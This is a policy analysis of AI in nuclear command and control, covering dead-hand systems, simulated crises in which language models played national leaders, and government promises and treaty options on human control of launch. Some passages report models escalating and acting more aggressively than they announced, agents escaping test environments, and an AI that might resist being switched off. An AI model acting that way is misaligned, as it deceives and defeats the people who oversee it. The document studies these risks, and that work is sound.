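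Singer adds that AI copes badly with manipulated inputs. An enemy would have had to imitate several effects of a nuclear explosion at once to fool Perimeter's sensors, but a single odd pattern might fool a learned system that happens to treat it as decisive. An enemy with a stolen copy of the system could search for such a pattern by trial and error. The enemy would more likely want to hide a real attack than fake one, since few governments would want to provoke retaliation against themselves, though a terrorist group hoping for a war between two other countries might prefer a fake.

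Testing can't make up for all this. If a system passes *n* realistic, independent tests without an error, its engineers can claim with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a dead hand had a 1% chance of falsely registering an attack in each crisis. Demonstrating even that error rate would take about 300 realistic crises without a mistake, far more than the nuclear age has produced. A simulator can generate millions of crises, but its designers have never seen a nuclear attack either. With a fixed rule, engineers can at least test each sensor separately and reason about how the rule combines their readings.

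Fixed rules aren't always better than AI, though. Lin argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the training data of November 1979 for a real attack, because realistic training data looks like one by definition. A fixed rule connected to the early-warning computer would have made the same mistake.

### The case for using AI anyway

AI could make a false launch less likely if people used it to check warnings rather than to act on them. Agahi sees room for AI to improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. A duty officer has time to consult only a few sources, but a program could compare a warning with every sensor, maintenance log and announced rocket launch within seconds. In 1995, that might have turned up the Norwegian notice that never reached the Russian radar operators. Leaders could also use the time saved,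 eight minutes in the earlier illustrative timeline, to decide how to respond.

The danger depends on what the program's output can change. If it can only cast doubt on a warning, its mistakes might delay or prevent a justified launch, but they can't start a war. A country with submarines at sea can tolerate such mistakes more easily than one that relies on missiles in silos. However, officers who are used to the program catching false alarms may assume that any warning it doesn't flag is real.

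Faster warning also doesn't reveal what the other side intends. A commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, cautions that warning may "outrun understanding" and gives the example of China's military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024. Taiwan could see the ships and aircraft, but they might have been a political signal, an attempt at coercion or preparation for war. The time gained by faster warning may also be lost, because Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) predicts that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement.

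### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers cannot observe an AI in a real nuclear crisis, so they have run simulated crises in which language models, the technology behind chatbots, play national leaders.

An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had eight AI agents govern imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. The agents chose from 27 actions, from trade negotiations to nuclear attack. One model played all eight countries in each simulation, and the researchers compared five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack and others with no conflict.

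All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even from the neutral start. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases an agent used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues cautioned that the details of their prompts probably affected the results.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the computer occasionally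 replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced was told.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached four levels of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or posturing | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
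| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Models reached full-scale war only three times in the study, although Singer's summary that they "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time" makes it sound almost inevitable. Two of the three cases were simulated accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the website LessWrong, objects that these accidents could only escalate a conflict and happened only once a game had reached nuclear levels. That is a fair criticism of the 14% figure, although neither of GPT-5.2's own choices was restrained.

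Two other results are harder to explain away. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when it was losing badly. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% (one in six) of its games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

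These games can't be used to estimate how likely an AI launch system would be to fire. The models played leaders in a contest that somebody had to win, and they chose how to get their way. A dead hand would have to judge whether an attack had happened, and its designers could limit it to that decision. A language model in the role of a leader may also be imitating the thrillers and strategy books in its training data.

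The deadline result matters for testing because an engineer who had tried GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have concluded that it hardly ever used nuclear weapons. That conclusion would have been wrong in every game with a deadline, and a decision to launch on warning is always made under a deadline.

### The argument in three premises

People who warn about losing control of AI usually mean something worse than a faulty detector. They mean an AI system that acts against the intentions of those responsible for it, in a way they can't correct in time. The argument that this could cause a nuclear launch has three premises:

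1. The AI can cause a launch.
2. It may pursue something its owners did not intend.
3. Nobody can stop it in time.

A fully automatic dead hand makes the first premise true by design. Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed entrusting the launch decision to a computer, but Lowther and McGiffin came close enough in 2019 to make his claim doubtful. An AI with no connection to nuclear weapons could also contribute to a launch. Lin imagines one authorized to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites. If the enemy used those satellites for its nuclear forces, it might see their loss as a strategic threat.

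The second premise can apply to a detector in a fairly mundane way. Designers have to specify how bad each kind of error is. If they count a missed attack as 1,000 times worse than a false launch (an illustrative figure), the system will score best by launching whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.1%, which follows their specification but isn't what they wanted.

The risk is more alarming with AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps and choose their own methods. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. An agent told to keep retaliation possible might treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle, because it couldn't retaliate while off.

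A narrow detector with no tools and no ability to plan would have no way to resist being switched off. Designers could therefore avoid most of this danger by keeping the system simple, but a simple system can't distinguish a terrorist bomb in Moscow from a decapitation strike. Making that distinction requires some understanding of politics, foreign news and what an enemy would gain by attacking. The more general ability designers add for this purpose, the more seriously they have to take the risk that the system will resist being switched off.

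Dead hands fit the third premise unusually well. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, whereas operators can shut down most misbehaving programs and repair some of the damage. An off switch would be useful to an enemy planning a decapitation strike, so designers have a reason to make it hard to reach. The people with the authority to stop the system may also be dead by the time it is supposed to act.

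A dead hand with fixed rules already satisfies the first and third premises. It can launch by mistake, but it can't acquire an aim that its designers didn't specify. AI adds that possibility, and nobody has the evidence to make a credible estimate of how likely that is.

### How much a person in the loop would help

If a person has to decide on a launch, an AI can't cause one alone, but a capable AI could mislead that person into launching.

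Payne's games offer some evidence that models can mislead. Claude mostly did what it announced while the stakes were low, which built trust. At middle levels of escalation, after the game had turned nuclear, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than those it had announced. But the rules allowed bluffing against an enemy, so this is weak evidence that a model would deceive its own side.

People could lose control to an AI even if it deceived no one, because they tend to accept what a machine tells them without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that selected bombing targets in Gaza, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

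A more recent case came closer to a clash between nuclear powers. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published that September, revealed that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it. Military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the error, and one source believed it had almost started a war.

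Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. That's plausible, but how the analyst used the AI isn't publicly known. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs crisis simulations at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told him that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thought AI made it much easier to be confident in the data while making its source much harder to see. People eventually caught the mistake, but launching a missile takes much less time than boarding a ship, so there would be less time to catch a similar one.

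Even accurate information can lead people to a bad decision. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a war with Iran that the United States could win on the ground, or end sooner and without further American troop deaths by a nuclear strike on a city. Support for the strike was 31.6% if it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% if it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin attribute the small difference to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims.

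The researchers then presented both strikes together. Support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%, but support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40%, because killing 100,000 people looked moderate by comparison. Scientific American compares this effect to a cinema selling a medium popcorn mainly to make the large one look like a good deal.

The experiment surveyed ordinary citizens, not presidents, and did not involve AI. But a program that drew up a president's options could unintentionally make a nuclear strike more likely by listing a worse option beside it. Slovic and Lin argue that making AI more accurate wouldn't solve this problem, and they want institutional guardrails to protect leaders from their worst impulses.

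The objection is therefore right that a person in the loop is only a partial barrier. In the talk *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) asked what being in the loop means for a president who sees only AI-driven screens.

Suppose an officer approves 90% of an AI's mistaken recommendations to launch, and so stops one in ten. A second officer who must also agree, but reads the same screen, may stop hardly any more. If the second officer instead checks by a separate radio and telephone line, and approves only 30% of the mistakes on that evidence, 27% get past both officers. To mislead them both, an AI would have to control the radio and telephone as well as the screen. A very capable system with access to military networks might be able to do that, but it would be much harder than putting a false warning on one screen.

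If an AI system showed the officers in a dead hand's bunker a 97% chance that their country was under attack, they would struggle to check whether the estimate was reliable, because they would already have lost their telephone line.

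## What governments have promised about human control of launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons. The wording matters because some of these promises would allow officers in a bunker, cut off from their leaders, to decide whether to launch based on a machine's estimate, while others arguably would not.

### The Western statements of 2022

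In 2021 an American government commission on AI recommended that the leading powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the official statements made since then, most of which express the idea more loosely. In June 2022 Britain promised in its defence AI strategy to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems.

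Two months later the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions to use nuclear weapons. They made the promise in a joint working paper at a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises those three, Russia and China as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire the weapons. The promise is unusually broad because it covers the information that reaches a leader and the steps that carry out an order, as well as the decision itself.

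Shanahan considers the international consensus an agreement in principle rather than in practice, and he points out that the paper does not mention AI. But because the promise is not limited to AI, it applies to any machine, including one like Perimeter that follows fixed rules.

In October 2022 the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, its main statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Such promises are political commitments, which a later government could withdraw by publishing a new policy.

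### What Congress did

Some members of Congress wanted a firmer commitment in law, which a later president could not drop without Congress. In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system not under "meaningful human control". The bill lapsed without passing when that Congress ended in January 2025.

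In December 2024 Congress settled for a one-sentence policy statement in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, the yearly law that sets military policy. Section 1638 makes it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

Because this is a law, it stays in force when the president changes. It is still fairly weak, since "should not" is weaker than "must not" and a statement of policy normally carries no penalty. It also covers only AI, so it arguably wouldn't apply to an American copy of Perimeter that used fixed rules.

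### The summits and the Biden–Xi statement

Diplomats had mixed success in getting the Western wording into wider agreements on military AI. In its original draft of a declaration on the subject, from early 2023, the State Department told governments to keep human control of all actions critical to nuclear decisions. Shanahan notes that the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The sentence returned in the Blueprint for Action, a voluntary document from a 2024 summit in South Korea. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it.

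Thubron reports in *US seeks assurance from China and Russia* that the United States asked both countries to match its commitment to human control of launch, which Paul Dean, a State Department official, called "clear and strong."

China agreed to a narrower version. At a meeting on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Western paper of 2022 also covers the information behind the decision and the steps after it. The 2024 statement was not a treaty, and Biden left office two months later.

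### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The resolution "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight of their nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not those systems use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

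Despite the verb "demands", the resolution is not legally binding. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

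France and Britain voted against the text even though it quotes their own promise with approval. According to RSIS, they and the United States objected that it left out the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves before the UN General Assembly did. Pakistan wanted the text to cover dangers beyond NC3 and to recognise that nuclear states differ in how they manage these systems and how much they disclose.

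The vote suggests that these six countries don't want other countries to define human control for them. It is weak evidence that any of them wants to let a machine decide, because none of these reasons is an argument for doing that.

The United States also opposes UN involvement in AI beyond nuclear weapons. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against. In its *Explanation of vote* on that text, the United States promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

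The general resolution set up informal talks in Geneva in 2026. Many participants said people must make nuclear decisions, but Russia's representative opposed any binding measures, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

Countries without nuclear weapons have kept pressing nuclear states to ensure human control. The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons made this call at a UN conference on 4 December 2026, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

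### The American position under Trump

The Trump administration has maintained the American promise with slightly different wording. In its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference, it promises to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The words "in all cases", also in the 2022 policy, seem to rule out an exception for a surprise attack. But the 2022 version required a human for "all actions critical to" informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, and the new version omits that phrase. A lawyer could argue that the policy now requires only one person somewhere in each process. There is no sign that the administration intended this, and the simplest reading is that the policy hasn't changed.

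But the promise about "informing" decisions is becoming harder to interpret. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral to" its mission and helped it interpret vast amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). An officer who only passes on the software's interpretation might still satisfy the promise.

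The Pentagon may soon have a chance to revisit the wording on human control of launch. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that by August 2026 the Pentagon was planning to revise its guidance on using nuclear weapons and to give tactical ones a larger role.

Members of the 2026 NPT review conference could not agree on a final document, so the separate national promises did not become a common one. *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reports that the conference's president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, called the failure "not surprising".

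### The other nuclear-armed states

Russia told the same conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. Even allowing for the unofficial translation, this is vague, and Russia seems to prefer vague wording. In December 2024 it called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them clearly.

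Russia's complaint about definitions is reasonable, because these phrases are hard to define precisely. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, negotiators on autonomous weapons gave particular attention in 2025 to another phrase that Russia opposes, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". But a government that wanted clarity could propose its own definition.

A Chinese white paper of November 2025 repeats the country's general position that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control. Ultimate responsibility is a loose standard, because a leader can be responsible for a launch that a machine carried out.

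In February 2026, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control." Pakistan has said that it supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and has urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse the principle.

North Korea and Israel have made no comparable promise. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and a promise to keep them under human control would imply that it has them.

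North Korea has moved in the opposite direction. A law it passed in September 2022 orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law doesn't specify whether a person or a machine would launch the weapons, so it might describe a dead hand or only standing orders to officers, like those the United States had in the 1960s. Either way, it is the only public commitment to automatic retaliation by a nuclear-armed state.

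### Comparing the words

Nuclear states have not agreed on what human control means, and they have held no sustained talks on how to put it into practice, as the Arms Control Association complains. Under the Pentagon's definitions for weapons in general, a person is "in the loop" if that person must select and authorise specific targets, and "on the loop" if the person can only intervene to stop the weapon. A dead hand that launched after ten minutes unless an officer cancelled the launch would therefore fail an "in the loop" test, but its owner might still claim that it had human "oversight".

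The table shows how the main texts would apply to Perimeter if its duty crew could refuse to launch, which is the more favourable account of the crew's disputed role. Each text is assumed to apply to the country that owned the system.

| Text | What it covers | Does it bind later governments? | Would a Perimeter with a duty crew comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | Political control of the weapons | No | Doubtful, since the officers are not political leaders |
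| American, British and French paper, August 2022 | The decision, the information behind it and its execution | No | Doubtful, since missiles would fire without their own crews |
| American policy, 2022 and 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | No | Doubtful, since the president might be dead |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision only | No | Yes |
| American statute, fiscal 2025 | Executing the president's decisions | Yes, until Congress changes it, but it only says "should" | Probably outside its scope, unless the system used AI |
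| Block Nuclear Launch bill, 2023 | Launch by autonomous systems | It would have, by restricting spending | Depends on what "meaningful" means |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | The whole command system | No, and it does not bind present ones | Probably |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | Decisions | No | Yes |
| Russian report, 2026 | A "decisive role" for people | No | Yes |

Perimeter can most easily meet the narrowest promises of human control. Murray, in *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday*, calls the deployed Soviet system "nearly automatic", but a few junior officers who could decline to launch would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, even if their only evidence came from the machine. SIPRI (2025) wants governments to go beyond the phrase "human in the loop" and specify how much human control they need.

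The broader promises create difficulties for the countries that made them. Britain's letters of last resort count as political control only if a prime minister can exercise it in advance and in writing. If so, a Soviet leader who authorised activating Perimeter could claim to have exercised the same control. The American wording applies when there is a president, or a successor, whose decision people can carry out. It doesn't cover what should happen when there is none, which is the situation a dead hand is designed for.

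No government has specified in these promises when the human decision must take place. Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 proposal, in which the president chooses responses in advance and AI later orders one, conflicts with current American policy, which requires human involvement in informing and executing the decision as well as making it. But a government could argue that such a system met the Biden–Xi standard, because a person had decided to use nuclear weapons, perhaps years before the attack. It could make the same argument for a version of Perimeter with no crew, since a general would have had to switch it on.

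## What a ban on automatic launch would achieve

Most government promises of human control could still allow a machine to launch nuclear weapons on a decision a person made years earlier. A treaty could prohibit this, but advocates propose different bans, and which systems would be removed depends on the version.

### Three possible bans

A narrow ban would forbid any launch unless a person decides on it after signs of an attack appear. It would rule out a dead hand without a crew, and the system Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019 if that system would launch without the president's approval. It might not remove any existing system. Perimeter would be illegal only if its crew just carries out a procedure and cannot refuse to launch.

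A ban would need careful wording, because one that mentioned only AI would not cover a machine that follows fixed rules, and one that required only "human control" might permit almost anything. In a working paper on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) wrote that direct control is not the only way to keep AI under human control. The other ways it listed include making a system more reliable, limiting its targets and operating time, and being able to deactivate it. By that standard, a dead hand with a fixed target list and an off switch might count as under human control even if it had no crew.

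A broader ban would also forbid dead hands that have a crew. This would cover Perimeter whichever account of how it works is correct, but the treaty's drafters would have to decide what else to include. Schwartz and Horowitz treat pre-delegation as closely related to automated launch, since both give launch authority to a person or machine less likely to hold back. If the treaty covered every arrangement for retaliating after the leaders' deaths, Britain would have to give up its letters of last resort, and would surely refuse. If it covered only machines that pass launch authority to a crew, Russia might be the only country with anything to give up, and would want something in return.

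Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, suggest a different international ban, on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which steer themselves. They consider it achievable in the near term, partly because they believe nobody has such a system in operation yet. The ban would stop Poseidon and probably Burevestnik, but people or machines could still order a launch as before. Drafters would have to exempt ballistic missiles, which also guide themselves. Su and colleagues add that the ban might need to cover conventional weapons that can carry nuclear warheads, so that states could not avoid it by relabelling weapons. Including these weapons would make agreement much harder, because several countries are developing large underwater drones for ordinary naval use.

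| System | Ban on launch decisions without a person | Ban on all dead hands | Ban on self-steering nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead hand without a crew | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Perimeter, if the crew can refuse | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Perimeter, if the crew cannot refuse | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Pre-delegation and British letters | Allowed | Depends on the wording | Allowed |
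| Poseidon | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Burevestnik | Allowed | Allowed | Probably forbidden |

### The case for the narrow ban

Governments have come closest to promising the narrow ban, so it has the best chance of becoming a treaty. The case for it has four premises:

1. Without a ban, some state might let a machine launch nuclear weapons.
2. That machine would cause more nuclear wars than it prevented.
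3. A ban would make the state less likely to build it.
4. The ban would not lead to something just as dangerous.

The second premise depends mainly on whether the machine's safeguards are independent and on how likely the state is to be attacked. Critics mostly challenge the other three premises.

### Whether states would abstain anyway

Singer thinks Biden and Xi found it easy to rule out AI launch decisions in 2024 because neither would ever have considered them. He calls such measures "purely symbolic". Rodgers and Horschig (2026), however, argue in *Three arms control proposals for a post-New START world* that a ban should be an "easy win" because it would only codify what several nuclear states already do, which is keep a person in the loop.

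A ban on automatic launch would matter for states that might change their minds about building such a system. Singer is right that signing a ban achieves little if the leader would never have built the system. In December 2024 Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said that replacing a person in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". Su and colleagues report his explanation that the AI his forces were introducing, even for routine tasks, had not yet been "fully studied and worked out". He also said that weapons of such power need constant human attention. The first reason weakens as the technology improves, but the second will last. Shanahan expects states to become more likely to put AI directly into nuclear command if no agreement or norm limits it.

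The states it would be most useful to bind seem least willing to accept a ban. North Korea has a law that orders automatic retaliation. Russia argues that it is premature to discuss prohibitions on military AI until countries agree on terms, including what "AI" means. This is a poor objection to the narrow ban, which could apply to any machine and so would not need to define AI.

The United States rejects UN control over AI, so it might object to the forum more than to the rule, but a treaty among the nuclear states would not need a UN body. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

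### Promises that nobody can check

Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to confirm that a launch requires a person's approval. A government could show them a control room where an officer must turn a key, and hide a second circuit that bypasses the key. Or it could change the software after they left. Schwartz and Horowitz support a ban but concede that checking compliance might be impossible. Russia raises the same difficulty about rules for AI in nuclear command, according to Rodgers and Horschig.

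Spies might catch a cheat, but American intelligence took Perimeter's 1984 exercise for an ordinary missile test.

Two earlier promises suggest what to expect. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to place nuclear weapons in orbit but has no procedure for inspecting satellites before launch. Rodgers and Horschig write that no country has put one there. But they think this is because nuclear powers saw large risks and little benefit in such weapons, so the treaty may deserve only part of the credit. The treaty is also under strain. Russia is allegedly building a nuclear weapon for space, and China has tested a system that travels partway around the Earth before releasing its weapon, which arguably complies with the treaty's wording.

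The major powers have also promised to stop testing nuclear weapons. Monitoring stations can detect large explosions but may miss very small ones, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not define a nuclear test. Since 2019 the United States has repeatedly raised concerns that Russia and China may be conducting very small tests. In 2025 Trump said that the United States would resume testing on an "equal basis". The lack of a clear definition helped produce an accusation that became a reason to abandon the promise. Launch software would be even harder to monitor, because a violation need not produce an explosion.

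These cases suggest that unverified promises can last for decades when states have little desire to break them, and that vague wording makes them fragile. A treaty on automatic launch should therefore specify when a person must decide and what that person must be able to refuse.

However, cheating would matter less under this treaty than under most. A state that kept its promise not to build extra missiles may be at a disadvantage if a rival secretly built them. A rival's secret uncrewed dead hand would expose the complying state to a higher risk of accidental war, but that state would lose little by complying, because building its own dead hand would not reduce that risk.

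A state that cheated on the ban would also lose much of the benefit it sought, because a secret dead hand adds little deterrence. It might still want one to reassure its own leaders, but the narrow ban would allow a crewed system for that.

Schwartz and Horowitz rely on a simpler idea, that a government would face worse consequences if caught breaking a formal public commitment. This would probably have only a modest effect on a government that already ignores sanctions and bad publicity. The effect may be stronger inside the government, where a general or engineer who opposed the system could point to the treaty.

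### States that fear decapitation

A ban might leave a vulnerable state unsure that it could retaliate. Pakistan shows how little time such a state may have. During the fighting of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is too little time to consult the generals and make a careful decision.

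The missile was not nuclear, though. A machine programmed to assume that it was, and to decide within 30 seconds, could have started a nuclear war over a conventional strike. Requiring the machine to wait for a nuclear explosion would have prevented that mistake, but by then speed would matter less, and surviving officers could decide whether to retaliate if they had the authority.

The narrow ban would still allow a frightened state to give more people launch authority, build a crewed dead hand, write letters of last resort or move its missiles around. But Goldstein and Salib warn that giving more people launch authority would raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. A ban might not reduce the danger much if it persuaded a state to give twenty colonels the codes instead of building a machine, so the fourth premise is the weakest.

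A ban on all dead hands would make this problem worse, because it would also prohibit the crewed version and leave a frightened state with fewer safe choices. That is a good reason to prefer the narrow ban, even though Perimeter would remain in place.

### AI that shapes the decision

Even if every nuclear state signed and obeyed the ban, AI could mislead a president into ordering a launch. Shanahan worries more about this than about automated launch.

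A wider treaty could try to cover this. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that the Rome Declaration, issued in July 2026 by a meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts, calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The proposed treaty aims to cover more of the danger, but no government would admit that its own integration was reckless. States also want to use AI to analyse warnings, and might refuse to sign a treaty that they thought threatened this.

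More specific rules might work better. The Arms Control Association suggests that nuclear states discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. It also wants military officials to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check their practices. These measures could accompany a narrow ban. The objection shows that such a ban would not be enough, but that is a reason not to sign one only if leaders would then stop worrying about the AI used to prepare their briefings.

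### An illustrative estimate

All the numbers in this estimate are illustrative. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some state will build a dead hand without a crew, and that a ban would cut this by a fifth, to 4%. Suppose also that the system would serve for ten years and add a yearly risk of false launch of 1 in 4,000, the earlier figure for a machine whose safeguards have a common cause of failure. The chance of nuclear war that the ban averts is:

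0.05 × 0.2 × 1/4,000 × 10 = 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000

A 1 in 40,000 chance is small, but if the war would kill 100 million people, removing that chance would save 2,500 lives on average, which is a lot for a treaty that would cost little money.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the answer. But some inputs are much more uncertain than others. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while holding the rest fixed.

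| Input | Low value | Chance of war averted | High value | Chance of war averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a state builds the system | 1% | 1 in 200,000 | 20% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of that chance the ban removes | 5% | 1 in 160,000 | 50% | 1 in 16,000 |
| Yearly risk of a false launch | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Years in service | 5 | 1 in 80,000 | 40 | 1 in 10,000 |

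The yearly risk affects the estimated benefit of a ban by far the most, changing it about 500-fold. The low value assumes independent safeguards, while the high value assumes a system that is always on and has a common cause of failure. The ban's benefit therefore depends more on the system's design than on the success of diplomacy.

The formula includes only the wars a dead hand would start. If the dead hand would also have prevented deliberate attacks at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the ban's benefit falls to about 1 in 67,000. If that rate is above 1 in 4,000 a year, the ban makes nuclear war more likely. The benefit also falls, to 1 in 80,000, if a state that obeys the ban builds a crewed dead hand instead and the crew stops half of the false launches.

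Imitation, by contrast, would increase the benefit of a ban. If each uncrewed system led one rival to copy it, preventing the first would prevent both, and the benefit would double to 1 in 20,000. In survey experiments on automated threats, Schwartz and Horowitz found that members of the British public who read about an automated nuclear threat were more supportive of military spending, and less supportive of nuclear disarmament, than those who read a threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. This hints at how rivals might react, but supporting a larger defence budget is very different from wanting a dead hand.

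The estimate also leaves out the ban's effect on coercion. A government that announced an automatic launch system to frighten its neighbours would be admitting that it had broken the treaty, and other states could agree in advance on how to respond. This benefit is likely to be small in the worst cases, because breaking one more treaty would probably not deter a leader who had just invaded a NATO country.

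Negotiations could be useful even if they failed, because officials would have to explain what they mean by a human decision. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and their officials could start the negotiations there. However, diplomats have limited time, and Singer would rather they spent it on limiting hypersonic weapons. Inspectors could check such limits more easily than limits on software, because the weapons are physical objects.

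### What else would reduce the risk

Schwartz and Horowitz consider stronger second-strike forces the surest way for a nuclear state to avoid the trap of automated threats. A state that trusts its submarines and mobile missiles to survive has much less reason to want a dead hand, whether or not it has signed a ban. But stronger forces are expensive, take time to build, and could alarm a rival. New missiles that are harder to destroy but also more accurate could make the other side fear a first strike and consider automating its own retaliation.

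Another proposal is for states to announce penalties, such as economic sanctions, for anyone they discover building an automated system. This could work without a treaty, but only against a country that still has trade to lose, and only if the evidence is good enough to persuade other governments to join in.

They also propose requiring countries that sign the ban to write it into domestic law. This would be most useful where courts and legislatures can restrain a leader. In Russia or North Korea, a leader who wanted an automatic launch system could change the law. The American statute on AI and nuclear weapons is worded only as what "should not" happen, so Congress could strengthen it by refusing to fund any system that can launch without a human decision.

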